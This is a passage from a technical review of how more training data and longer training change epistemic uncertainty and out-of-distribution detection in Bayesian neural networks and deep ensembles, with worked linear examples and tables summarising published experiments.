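| 60,000 | 938 | 562,800 | 56 |

These counts include the last, incomplete batch of each epoch. The largest dataset has 600 times as many images as the smallest, and training on it takes 469 times as many steps.

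The last column shows roughly how far training could move any one parameter. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. The result usually lies between −1 and 1, and Adam multiplies it by the learning rate to get the update. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) therefore describes the learning rate as an approximate upper bound on the size of each update. At a rate of 0.0001, 1,200 steps can move a parameter by only about 0.12, even if every step goes in the same direction.

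That distance is small compared with the prior's standard deviation of 1. The limit applies to the parameters that control each weight's mean and standard deviation. With 100 images, the approximate posterior may therefore have stayed close to its starting point. The network could have been bad at detection because it had barely trained, even if 100 images contained enough information for it to do better. This could also explain its larger prediction error.

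The epoch sweep makes this explanation more plausible, because separation rose with more training steps even when the amount of data stayed the same. At least part of the improvement in the training-size sweep therefore probably came from the extra steps. The explanation is strongest for the smallest datasets. At 10,000 images the network already takes 94,200 steps, so any further improvement between 10,000 and 60,000 images is more likely to come from the data, although longer training could still contribute.

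An experiment with a language model shows how misleading a fixed number of epochs can be. *C-VARC* (2025) trained the model on subsets of a Chinese collection of value rules and tested it on moral questions:

| Training examples | Epochs | Optimiser steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 | 626 | 84.86 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 625 | 85.20 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1,250 | 81.98 |

Doubling the data appears to lower the score by almost three points when both sizes are trained for two epochs, but raises it slightly when the number of steps is nearly constant. Matching the number of steps can therefore reverse the apparent effect of data. The experiment used one random seed and did not measure uncertainty, so its results don't indicate the direction of the effect in a Bayesian network.

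Other studies of epistemic uncertainty have the same problem. Fellaji and Pennerath, who report some contrary results, trained their fully connected networks for 100 epochs on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10 while varying the number of training images.

### A grid of runs that would separate the two

To separate the two effects, an experiment needs to vary the number of images and the number of steps independently. The following grid uses four training sizes and four step counts. Each cell gives the approximate number of epochs required:

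| Training images | 1,200 steps | 9,600 steps | 94,200 steps | 562,800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **600** | 4,800 | 47,100 | 281,400 |
| 1,000 | 75 | **600** | 5,888 | 35,175 |
| 10,000 | 7.6 | 61 | **600** | 3,585 |
| 60,000 | 1.3 | 10 | 100 | **600** |

If the original sweep used 600 epochs throughout, its runs lie on the bold diagonal, where the amount of data and the number of steps increase together. Only the amount of data changes down each column of the grid, and only the number of steps changes along each row.

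The top right cell, a network trained on 100 images for 562,800 steps, is the most informative. If this network detected OOD images about as well as one trained on 60,000 images for the same number of steps, more data would not be the reason for the original improvement. If it still did much worse, extra steps alone could not explain the improvement. A first check that needs less compute would be to train on 10,000 images for about eight epochs, which takes roughly as many steps as 600 epochs on 100 images.

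The full grid would not take much more training than the original sweep. With a constant learning rate, one long run can cover a whole row, because the experimenter can save the network at each of the four step counts. Four training sizes with five seeds each would take about 11.3 million steps, while the original 20 sizes with five seeds each would have taken about 9.9 million at 600 epochs per run.

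Fixing the number of training steps creates a different problem, because each example then appears less often as the dataset grows. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained robot controllers on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a task, with the number of steps fixed for each training method. Each video frame appeared about 17 times less often in training with 200 demonstrations than with 12. One pretrained controller's success rate stopped rising at around 70%. Cowling notes that the study cannot show whether such a plateau is a real limit or a sign of too little training.

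Researchers who compare batch sizes face a similar choice. *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018) points out that a fixed number of epochs favours small batches because they allow more updates, while a fixed number of steps might favour large batches because they use more examples.

The experiment therefore also needs runs that continue until training converges, however many steps that takes. *Scaling subjects in cross-modal alignment* (2026), a study of networks that relate brain recordings to video, shows why using the same step limit for every training size can mislead. For networks trained from random weights, a limit of 4,400 steps did no harm with fewer than 400 human subjects but was too low with more than about 1,000. Stopping there would have made it look as if more data no longer helped. For a variational network, a reasonable stopping rule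 is to train until the variational objective no longer improves, because the aim is to compare the fitted posterior approximations.

In Cowling's study, each larger training set contained all the demonstrations in the smaller ones, and the main comparisons used several random seeds. Both features are worth copying in a Bayesian version, which should also record the in-distribution threshold and the OOD spreads separately. The separation index can rise because networks agree more on familiar images or disagree more on unfamiliar ones, and the index alone does not show which happened.

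### How far the results apply

Ancell and colleagues expect their findings to extend to other image problems because their images are fairly complex. However, all of their sweeps use one synthetic regression task, so they do not test this. The task is also unusual because half of its training images are nearly identical apart from noise. More data might have a different effect on a dataset with many classes and no large group of similar images.

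Both OOD sets in the sweeps, which include photographs of dogs and pictures with 40% of their pixels replaced, look very different from the soft bright blobs in the training data. A harder test could use pictures with two events, or with one event of an unfamiliar shape. The milder blends come closer to this, but the training sweeps did not include them. More data might make the network's predictions agree on images closer to the training data too, and the published results cannot rule this out.

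Ancell and colleagues found that convolutional networks separated familiar images from OOD ones much better than fully connected networks did, although the fully connected networks gave more accurate confidence intervals on familiar images. The sweeps used only the convolutional design, so it is uncertain whether a fully connected network would improve with data in the same way.

All the networks also used the same standard normal prior and the same form of variational inference. Ancell and colleagues suggest studying the choice of prior in future work. The choice could matter a great deal because the prior determines how much networks' predictions can differ away from the training data. A deep ensemble might also respond differently to longer training, since its members have no weight variances to learn.

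## How does more training data change the separation?

More training data usually makes sampled networks agree more on familiar inputs. This lowers the threshold, which makes unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. But the networks may also agree more on unfamiliar inputs, which makes them harder to detect. Separation improves if uncertainty falls by a larger proportion on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones.

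### An exact example

Bayesian linear regression shows this without any approximation. The model predicts $y = w^\top \phi(x) + \varepsilon$, where $\phi(x)$ is a fixed list of features, $w$ holds the weights and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. As Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) set out in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, a Gaussian prior with covariance $\Sigma_0$ leads to a posterior with covariance

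$$\Sigma_N = \left(\Sigma_0^{-1} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \phi(x_n)\,\phi(x_n)^\top\right)^{-1}$$

after $N$ examples. The epistemic variance at a new input $x_*$ is $\phi(x_*)^\top \Sigma_N\, \phi(x_*)$. An extra example can never raise this variance at any input, familiar or not.

Suppose two features are uncorrelated, and the noise variance and the prior variance of both weights are 1. In the training data, the first feature has a typical size of 1 and the second a typical size of 0.1. The information an example provides about a weight is proportional to the square of the feature, so each example provides 1% as much information about the second weight as about the first. After $N$ examples, the variance is $1/(1+N)$ for an input with features (1, 0), which lies in a familiar direction, and $1/(1+0.01N)$ for an input with features (0, 1), which lies in an unfamiliar direction.

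| Training examples | Familiar variance | Unfamiliar variance | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.0909 | 0.909 | 10 | 0.818 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.500 | 50 | 0.490 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0909 | 91 | 0.090 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99 | 0.010 |

The ratio grows towards 100 even though both variances fall. Most of the growth comes early, while the data still constrain the unfamiliar direction only weakly. Later, both variances fall in proportion to $1/N$ and the ratio hardly changes.

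The difference between the variances peaks at ten examples and then shrinks, so a researcher who reports only the difference could conclude that more data reduces the separation. The ratio is a better measure for a detector, because the threshold is set from the spreads of familiar inputs and shrinks with them. Dividing every spread by ten would change neither the AUROC nor the separation index.

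If the training examples carried no information about the second weight, its variance would stay at 1 and the ratio would be $1+N$, which grows without bound as $N$ increases. This happens to the weights on always-black pixels. Rosso and colleagues derive a similar result for a Laplace approximation that treats the network as linear around its trained weights. Their result uses the gradient of an output with respect to the weights, which measures how the output responds to each weight. If an input's gradient is orthogonal to the gradients of all the training inputs, the variance of the output for that input stays at its prior value.

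The ratio can also fall under exact inference. Suppose the unfamiliar weight has a prior variance of 100, but each example carries as much information about it as about the familiar one. The ratio then falls from 100 before training to 1.1 after ten examples, because the data quickly outweigh the prior.

### Depth maps and street scenes

Kendall and Gal made an early comparison of this kind using Monte Carlo dropout with 50 samples per image. One network estimated the depth of each pixel in Make3D, which has 400 training images of outdoor scenes. Another labelled each pixel in CamVid, which has 367 training images of street scenes. They trained each network on a quarter, half or all of its training set. The OOD images came from NYUv2, a collection of indoor scenes.

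| Training data | Variance, same dataset | Variance, NYUv2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make3D, a quarter | 7.73 | 15.0 | 1.9 |
| Make3D, half | 4.38 | – | – |
| Make3D, all | 2.78 | 4.87 | 1.8 |
| CamVid, a quarter | 1.96 | 10.9 | 5.6 |
| CamVid, half | 1.66 | – | – |
| CamVid, all | 1.36 | 11.8 | 8.7 |

The CamVid figures are variances of the raw class scores, in thousandths, so they are not comparable with the Make3D figures. The ratios are.

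Kendall and Gal conclude that enough training data can remove epistemic uncertainty on familiar images but not on OOD ones. The CamVid results support this, since uncertainty fell on street scenes and rose slightly on indoor ones. The Make3D results do not, because uncertainty fell by about two-thirds on both kinds of image and the ratio between the two uncertainties barely changed.

The low Make3D ratios may partly reflect missing labels. Kendall and Gal note that the dataset has no depth labels beyond 70 metres and that these distant regions dominate the epistemic uncertainty. If the in-distribution average includes these regions, it is higher than it would be for labelled pixels alone.

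These figures are means over every pixel in a test set, so they don't measure how much the two distributions overlap. A CamVid ratio of 8.7 could come from high uncertainty on nearly every indoor pixel or from extreme uncertainty on a few.

### The epistemic uncertainty hole

In Kendall and Gal's results, uncertainty on familiar inputs falls as training data increase. Fellaji and Pennerath found that it can also rise. They trained ten ResNet-18 image classifiers on subsets of CIFAR-10 and used mutual information to measure uncertainty on the CIFAR-10 test images. Adding data increased uncertainty until the training set reached about 1,000 images, then reduced it.

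With very little training data, the measure was also almost useless for identifying wrong predictions, because correctly and incorrectly classified images had similar, narrowly distributed uncertainties. With large training sets, the misclassified images had clearly higher uncertainties.

Too little training could explain the low values, since mutual information is close to zero when all ten networks give nearly even probabilities. Undertraining is more likely on small subsets when the number of epochs is fixed.

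Fellaji and Pennerath then varied the width of the network as well as the amount of data. They used fully connected networks with two hidden layers, and measured uncertainty with both ensembles of ten and Monte Carlo dropout. On MNIST, more data lowered uncertainty on familiar images at every width, and pictures of clothing had a higher average uncertainty than digits throughout. On CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD images, the results depended on both width and data:

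| | Few training images | Many training images |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow networks | AUROC above 0.5 | AUROC below 0.5 |
| Wide networks | AUROC below 0.5 | Good detection |

More data therefore turned the widest networks from worse than guessing into good detectors, but made the narrowest networks worse than guessing. A study using only one width could have reported either trend, depending on the width. Fellaji and Pennerath call the low uncertainty of wide networks with little data the "epistemic uncertainty hole". A later section covers possible explanations for the effect of width.

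They had no explanation for why narrow networks fail with plenty of data. The linear example suggests one, though nobody has tested it on these networks. A narrow network has fewer weights, so a large dataset may largely determine its output on unfamiliar images too. In a linear model, an input with small feature values has a small variance, whatever it depicts. Plain, low-contrast pictures of house numbers could then have less uncertainty than ordinary photographs.

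### Must exact uncertainty fall?

In a follow-up, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) asked whether the measure or the approximation was at fault. In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, they prove that with an exact posterior, mutual information does not rise on average as independent examples arrive. Let $Y$ be the unknown label of a test input $x$, and let $Y'$ be the label of a new training example. The expected fall in mutual information is

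$$I_{\text{before}}(x) - \mathbb{E}\left[I_{\text{after}}(x)\right] = I(Y; Y'),$$

where the right-hand side is the mutual information between the two labels given the data so far. It is never negative. The proof relies on the two labels being independent once the weights are known, so that one can be informative about the other only through the weights.

The theorem holds for OOD inputs as well as familiar ones, so it does not guarantee that more data improves separation. It does imply that a new cat photograph reduces uncertainty about another input by exactly as much as the photograph's label helps to predict that input's label. The reduction should usually be larger for another cat photograph than for an image of a house number.

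Fellaji and colleagues tested how often real methods obey the rule. Their training sets ranged from 0.5% to 100% of the available images, and each larger set contained the smaller ones. They trained fully connected networks of several widths, on raw images for MNIST and on features from a pretrained network for the other two datasets. The table gives the share of steps to a larger dataset that lowered average mutual information on the test set:

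| Method | MNIST | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100% | 92% | 77% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, label smoothing | 78% | 55% | 38% |
| Deep ensemble | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| Evidential deep learning | 92% | 88% | 92% |

Label smoothing trains a network to give some probability to every class. It pushes all the sampled predictions towards the same even split across classes, which may explain why it is so often an exception to the rule.

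Fellaji and colleagues conclude that the violations must come from poor approximations to the posterior. This is probably the main cause, but there may be another. The theorem averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictions, and real labels can be more surprising. Suppose a model assigns 98% probability to a rule under which an image has a 99% chance of showing a cat, and 2% to a rule under which the chance is 50%. After one image that does not show a cat, the two rules are about equally probable, and mutual information rises from 0.03 to 0.19. If the model's assumptions are wrong, labels it gave low probability can be common even with exact inference.

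A method can also satisfy the rule often and still be a poor detector. Among networks trained on house numbers, with CIFAR-10 images as the OOD inputs, evidential deep learning satisfied the rule on 88% of steps but had an AUROC of only 0.604. Dropout with label smoothing satisfied it on 55% of steps and had the highest AUROC, at 0.851, averaged over all widths and training sizes.

### Power laws for uncertainty

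Rosso and colleagues studied many architectures and methods and found that average uncertainty often falls with the number of training examples $N$ as a power law, $N^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is negative. Classical theory predicts an exponent of −1 for epistemic variance in simple models where the data can determine every weight, but it doesn't apply to large neural networks, where many weight settings give the same predictions.

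Most of the experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 used a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the training set. They measured epistemic uncertainty as mutual information for Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and networks in which only the first one or two layers were Bayesian. Each dropout result for the ResNet classifiers was an average of ten runs with different subsets and initial weights. Epistemic uncertainty usually fell steadily as data increased, and the fitted trends suggested that even large datasets would not make it negligible.

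They also tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on CIFAR-10-C, which contains artificially corrupted versions of the test images. Average uncertainty on these images followed power laws too. If familiar and OOD uncertainty have exponents $\gamma_{\text{id}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{ood}}$, their ratio changes as

$$N^{\gamma_{\text{ood}} - \gamma_{\text{id}}}.$$

If the exponents were −0.5 and −0.3, for example, four times as much data would raise the ratio by 32%. If they were equal, the ratio would stay the same. Kendall and Gal's results for a quarter of the data and for all of it correspond to exponents of −0.74 and −0.81 for Make3D, and −0.26 and +0.06 for CamVid. A power law fits any two points, so these exponents are only the earlier table's results on a common scale.

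More training data is particularly likely to reduce OOD uncertainty on CIFAR-10-C because its images are corrupted versions of the classes the model trains on. Ordinary photographs of ships, for example, help the model recognise blurred ships. The result does not show that uncertainty about images of house numbers would fall at a similar rate. Like Kendall and Gal, Rosso and colleagues report average uncertainties, which do not measure how much the in-distribution and OOD uncertainties overlap.

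A fourfold range of training sizes is also a weak test of a power law, because many smooth curves look nearly straight over that range. A small experiment by Rosso and colleagues provides better evidence. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 units on a two-dimensional classification problem, using training sets of 100 to one million points, and sampled its posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. A line fitted to the results for sets of up to a few thousand points accurately predicted the epistemic uncertainty for the larger ones.

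The power laws do not contradict the hole. The smallest CIFAR-10 subset in these experiments had 12,500 images, while Fellaji and Pennerath's ensemble of ResNet-18s misbehaved below about 1,000. However, Rosso and colleagues found exceptions of their own:

- **A different optimiser.** Sharpness-aware minimisation favours weights where small changes barely affect the loss. When they combined it with dropout on CIFAR-10, epistemic uncertainty rose with more data. They suggest that the optimiser led to broad regions of weights containing more varied functions.
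- **Fine-tuning.** They fine-tuned Phi-2, a pretrained language model, and applied a Laplace approximation to a small set of added weights. Uncertainty was flat across all training sizes, probably because the pretraining data far outweighed the new examples.
- **Modular arithmetic.** A small GPT-2 language model learned to add numbers and take the remainder. Its uncertainty fell with more data but rose slightly for the largest subset. The pattern became clear only after very long training, and they blame the final rise on incomplete convergence and the limits of dropout.

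The exponents varied unpredictably with design choices, so a user cannot look up two exponents and calculate from them whether more data will improve a new detector.

For ensembles, part of the reason may be that disagreement has other sources besides limited data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that randomness in training contributes more to epistemic uncertainty than variation between possible training sets does. The paper suggests that enlarging the ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than adding data. A detector, however, needs disagreement to remain high on unfamiliar inputs.

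### Detection with 5,000 images or fewer

Raina and Schmah (2025) measured detection directly in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*. They trained a small convolutional network on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST digits, using variational inference and 500 posterior samples. The OOD sets were pictures of clothing, characters from 50 alphabets (Omniglot), Japanese characters (KMNIST) and printed letters (notMNIST). The table gives the AUROC of mutual information, with the average for a single ordinary network, scored by the entropy of its prediction, in the last column:

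| Training images | Clothing | Omniglot | KMNIST | notMNIST | Average | Single network, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.816 | 0.939 | 0.861 | 0.852 | 0.867 | 0.468 |
| 1,000 | 0.840 | 0.953 | 0.922 | 0.902 | 0.904 | 0.733 |
| 5,000 | 0.938 | 0.995 | 0.951 | 0.929 | 0.953 | 0.794 |

Detection improved with each increase in training data on all four OOD sets, consistent with the rise Ancell and colleagues found across their 20 training sizes. The Bayesian network's lead over the single network was largest with 500 images, at 0.40, when the single network did slightly worse than guessing on average. The lead fell to 0.17 with 1,000 images and 0.16 with 5,000.

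The tails of the distributions did not always separate better when the AUROC rose. To catch 95% of the clothing pictures, the detector also had to flag 50% of digits with 500 training images, 58% with 1,000 and 21% with 5,000. This false-alarm rate increased between 500 and 1,000 images even though the AUROC rose.

As in Ancell and colleagues' experiment, training length may explain part of the improvement. Raina and Schmah reserved a fifth of the images for validation and trained for 200 epochs with batches of 256, which gives at most 400 optimiser steps for the smallest set and 3,200 for the largest. They kept the weights with the best validation accuracy, so the networks they used may have had fewer steps.

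Mutual information did much worse in their CIFAR-10 experiment. With 5,000 training images, its average AUROC was 0.687, the lowest of the nine scores they tested. The entropy of the averaged prediction, from the same Bayesian network, reached 0.912. The posterior samples therefore contained useful information about which images were unfamiliar, but the disagreement between samples captured little of it.

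Raina and Schmah attribute the failure to the prior. For CIFAR-10 they used a Gaussian centred on weights from ImageNet training, and for MNIST a mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian. They argue that priors with several peaks represent uncertainty better, but both parts of the MNIST mixture were centred on zero, so that prior also had only one peak. The two experiments also differed in their images, architecture and use of pretraining, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the prior. A simpler possible explanation is that the pretrained prior kept the sampled networks too similar, as in the *probly* benchmark.

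### When only the last layer learns

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives an example of more training data making OOD detection worse. The researchers took features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted only a Bayesian linear layer on top to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a Laplace approximation for the layer's posterior. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and detection performance fell toward that of a single network using the most probable weights.

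The paper's conclusion that Bayesian methods and ensembles become worse at OOD detection with more in-distribution data is too general. In the experiment, new data could change only the last layer, so the features of in-distribution and OOD images stayed fixed. When all the layers are trained, more data can also improve the features and move the two kinds of image apart. The gains on MNIST at 5,000 images show that the predicted decline is not universal, at least over that range.

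The experiment used the maximum probability of the averaged prediction as its score, not mutual information. Averaging over a wide posterior makes this probability less extreme, but this effect disappears when the posterior is narrow. The experiment therefore shows that the benefit of Bayesian averaging can disappear with more data, but it doesn't directly measure how the ratio of epistemic uncertainties changes.

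The same paper accepts that pretraining on larger and more varied datasets reliably improves results on OOD benchmarks, because networks learn more features. It tested twelve models of different sizes on ImageNet and a difficult OOD set called ImageNet-OOD. A linear classifier fitted to labelled OOD examples had an AUROC below 0.95 even when it used features from the largest model, which was trained on internet-scale data. More varied data can teach a network to recognise fur or printed text, but another thousand photographs of the same three classes may only make the last layer more certain.

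### Error and weight variance are different quantities

Researchers also use "epistemic" and "uncertainty" for quantities other than disagreement, and these can change differently with more data. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure how far a single ordinary classifier's prediction is from the correct class probabilities $p$. They can calculate $p$ because they generate the images with normalising flows, models that assign an exact probability density to every image. Their epistemic error is $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, where $q$ is the classifier's prediction.

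On synthetic animal faces, this error fell from 0.160 to 0.026 for a ResNet-18 as the training set grew from 100 to 40,000 images. For a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, it fell only from 0.131 to 0.117. On synthetic ImageNet pictures, the error stopped falling between about 2,000 and 10,000 images, and for MobileNet, a compact network, it spiked in that range before falling again.

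Khorasani and colleagues suggest that MobileNet was overconfident on small datasets, which made its error artificially low, and that it later had to reorganise what it had learned. But confident mistakes increase this KL divergence, so overconfidence is a poor explanation for a low value. The spike is in one network's error, whereas the similar-looking rise in Fellaji and Pennerath's results is in the disagreement among ten networks. The scaling experiments also used only familiar images, so they do not show whether detection got worse during the spike.

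The variance of the weights can also be misleading. In *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the properties of molecules. Ordinary layers computed 64 features, and a Bayesian output layer combined them, with an independent Gaussian for each weight. On their main dataset, the average standard deviation of the output weights rose from 0.05 with 1% of the training data to 0.11 with 20%, while the uncertainty of the predictions fell. Five other datasets showed the same pattern.

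Both can happen because the epistemic variance of a prediction is approximately

$$\sum_i z_i^2\,\sigma_i^2,$$

where $z_i$ is a feature of the molecule and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its output weight. With more data, the networks relied more on features whose weights had low variance. The other weights could drift back towards the wide prior without much effect on familiar predictions.

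A made-up example with two features shows what this could mean for detection. The average weight standard deviation rises from 0.05 to 0.11, as in the experiment:

| | Weight standard deviations | Familiar features | Familiar spread | Unfamiliar features | Unfamiliar spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little data | 0.05, 0.05 | 1, 1 | 0.07 | 0.1, 1.4 | 0.07 |
| More data | 0.02, 0.20 | 1.4, 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.1, 1.4 | 0.28 |

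At first, the familiar and unfamiliar inputs have equal spreads. With more data, the unfamiliar input's spread is about eight times the familiar input's, because the unfamiliar input depends on the weight that the network no longer uses much. But if the earlier layers gave the unfamiliar input the features 1.4 and 0.1, its spread would be 0.03, the same as the familiar input's, and the detector would miss it.

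Choi and colleagues found that the most uncertain test molecules tended to lie in sparse regions at the edges of the feature space. This is encouraging, but they did not test molecules from a different source, so it is unknown whether such molecules would activate the high-variance weights.

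## How does longer training change the separation?

Longer training can help or hurt OOD detection. In a variational network, the variance of each weight takes many optimiser steps to reach its best value, and separation should improve as it gets closer. In a deep ensemble, training makes the networks' predictions more similar. This happens first on familiar inputs, which improves separation, but with enough training it can also happen on unfamiliar inputs, which reduces separation.

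### How weight variances converge

Unlu and Aitchison (2021), in *Variational Laplace for Bayesian neural networks*, derive the approximate best variance for a weight in a variational network:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{s^2} - H}.$$

Here $s^2$ is the prior variance and $H$ is the second derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to that weight, summed over the training set. Near a good fit, $H$ is normally negative because moving the weight in either direction makes the fit worse. With $s = 1$ and $H = -10{,}000$, the best standard deviation is 0.01. A weight that has no effect on the training predictions has $H = 0$ and should keep its prior standard deviation of 1. Such weights can make sampled networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

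At the start of training, the standard deviations contain no information from the data. Unlu and Aitchison's networks learn the logarithm of each standard deviation, which starts 3 below its prior value, so every standard deviation begins at about 5% of the prior's. With a learning rate of 0.0001, Adam moves a parameter by at most about 0.0001 per step. The table gives the fastest possible progress for the two example weights:

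| Optimiser steps | Standard deviation, $H = -10{,}000$ | Standard deviation, $H = 0$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.135 | 7 |
| 20,000 | 0.010 | 0.368 | 37 |
| 30,000 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 100 |

If the prediction for a familiar input depends only on the first weight, and the prediction for an unfamiliar input depends equally strongly on the second, the last column is also the ratio of their predictive spreads. If both weights' standard deviations started at the prior's value, the ratio would again start at 1, and the first weight's standard deviation would need at least 46,000 steps to shrink. In both cases, stopping training too early leaves the separation too small.

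Unlu and Aitchison found this problem in practice. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, so each epoch had 391 steps and a parameter could move by at most 0.04 per epoch. Over the first 100 epochs it could move by at most about 4, and a weight returning to its prior had to move by 3. That left little margin, because Adam takes steps of the maximum size only when the gradient stays the same from step to step. At epoch 100, the variational objective had clearly not converged. The learning rate then fell by a factor of ten, and again after epoch 150, so the last 100 epochs could add only about 0.2.

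They addressed this by raising the learning rate for the standard deviations alone. They tried 3, 10 and 30 times the normal rate, and chose 10 for their main experiments because it largely solved the problem. Their own method, which replaces random sampling of the weights with a formula based on curvature, was less sensitive to the rate, possibly because its gradients are more consistent.

For standard variational inference, the higher learning rate improved the variational objective, which means that the approximation came closer to the exact posterior, but accuracy and log-likelihood on test images got worse. Unlu and Aitchison explain that a network stopped early still has very small variances, so it behaves like an ordinary network with a little noise added to its weights. Choosing the learning rate by test accuracy could therefore result in variances that have not converged and sampled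 networks that hardly disagree on any input.

Unlu and Aitchison did not test OOD detection, but the formula suggests that converged variances should help with it when unfamiliar inputs depend on weights that the data do not determine. Slow convergence of the variances could also partly explain why separation rose with more epochs in Ancell and colleagues' experiment, although their networks were probably learning better means as well.

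### How ensemble disagreement fades

The members of a deep ensemble, which have no variances to learn, disagree because they start from different random weights and see the training examples in different orders. A linear model shows how training reduces the differences due to starting weights. If gradient descent takes very small steps on half the mean squared error, the difference between two models in one direction of weight space shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $t$ is training time and the rate $\lambda$ is the mean squared size of the corresponding feature in the training data. The features in the earlier linear example, with typical sizes 1 and 0.1, have rates of 1 and 0.01.

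Suppose that a familiar input depends on the first feature and an unfamiliar input on the second, and that both start with a spread of 1. The random order of examples adds independent noise with a spread of 0.01 to both. Independent variances add, so the total spread is

$$\sqrt{e^{-2\lambda t} + 0.01^2}.$$

The last column of the table gives the AUROC for an ensemble of five, assuming that the predictions are normally distributed and that all inputs of each kind have the same true spread.

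| Training time | Familiar spread | Unfamiliar spread | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.990 | 2.7 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.951 | 79 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.368 | 37 | 1.00 |
| 300 | 0.010 | 0.051 | 5.1 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 2.1 | 0.91 |
| 500 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 1.2 | 0.64 |

The ratio peaks at about 93 near $t = 7$. By then the familiar spread has almost reached the noise level, while the unfamiliar spread has barely changed. After that, only the unfamiliar spread falls much further, so the ratio shrinks. The AUROC stays near 1 for much longer, because a ratio of 5 is enough to rank almost every pair of inputs correctly. Some real familiar inputs have large spreads, so detection would get worse sooner than in the table.

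The late decline depends on two assumptions. The first is that the training data contain at least a little information about the unfamiliar direction. If $\lambda$ were exactly zero, the initial difference would never fade and the ratio would stay at 100, unless training included a penalty on large weights. Such a penalty adds a constant to the rate in every direction, so it slowly erases even the differences that the data don't affect. The second assumption is that the random order of examples adds the same noise to both inputs. If it added more to the unfamiliar input, the ratio would level off above 1.

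### Uncertainty that familiar data cannot remove

The case of $\lambda = 0$ has a Bayesian counterpart. Kendall and Gal describe epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data", and many other researchers define it similarly. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that this definition conflicts with mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty.

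The proof uses a problem with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every label at input 1 equals the hidden bit, while every label at input 0 is a fair coin flip independent of it. All the training data come from input 0, and the task is to predict the label at input 1.

The training labels have the same distribution whichever value the bit has, so by Bayes' rule the probability of each value stays at one half after any number of examples. Knowing the bit would make the prediction certain, so none of the uncertainty is aleatoric. The mutual information between the bit and the label stays at 0.693, the maximum for two classes. A single label from input 1 would reduce it to zero.

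Young concludes that there are two kinds of epistemic uncertainty. More data from the same source can remove "sample-reducible" uncertainty, but only data from a different source can remove "mechanism-reducible" uncertainty. The second kind helps an OOD detector because it stays high on unfamiliar inputs as the training set grows. The weights on always-black pixels are a more realistic example of this kind.

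In a noisy version of the problem, each label at input 1 has a 10% chance of being the opposite of the hidden bit, and the mutual information starts at 0.368. Ten labels from input 1 reduce it to at most 0.006 on average, but data from input 0 never change it.

The uncertainty is permanent only if the training set contains no examples from input 1. Young also considers training sets in which a small share $\eta$ of the examples come from input 1. With 10% label noise, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains on average as long as $n\eta$, the expected number of such examples, is below about 0.78. If one training example in 10,000 comes from input 1, this holds for training sets of up to about 7,800 examples. With much more data, the uncertainty eventually disappears.

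### Can familiar data increase uncertainty?

Young also argues that familiar data can make mechanism-reducible uncertainty worse. The value of an extra observation $Z$ for predicting a label $Y$, when $J$ is the unknown quantity and $D$ the existing data, is

$$I(J; Z \mid D) - I(J; Z \mid Y, D).$$

The first term is the information that $Z$ provides about $J$. The second is the information that $Z$ provides about $J$ when $Y$ is already known. If familiar data carry no information about $J$ on their own, the first term is zero, so the value is zero or negative.

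Young uses two Gaussian processes that are identical between −3 and 3 but have different amplitudes outside that range to show a negative value. At an input of 4, the mutual information between the label and the choice of process rose at every step from 0.0115 with two training points to 0.0145 with 32. At an input of 8, it stayed at 0.1155 because the expected increase was too small to measure.

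This does not contradict Fellaji and colleagues' theorem that extra data cannot raise mutual information on average under an exact posterior, because the theorem assumes that labels are independent once the unknown quantity is fixed. In Young's example, fixing the amplitude still leaves the function random, so nearby labels remain correlated. In a Bayesian neural network, the unknown quantity is the full set of weights, which determines the whole function, so the theorem applies and familiar data cannot increase the uncertainty on average. Young's two-input problem is also consistent with the theorem, because its uncertainty stays constant.

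Young turns the result into a statistical test. If familiar data carry no information about the unknown quantity, uncertainty should never fall as the training set grows, so a significant fall shows that they do carry some. In simulations, the test detected the fall in all ten trials where the data could identify the right model and gave no false alarms in the ten trials where they could not. The test requires computing the mutual information exactly, which is possible for a simulated prior but not for an ordinary neural network.

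### How an ensemble can lose its disagreement

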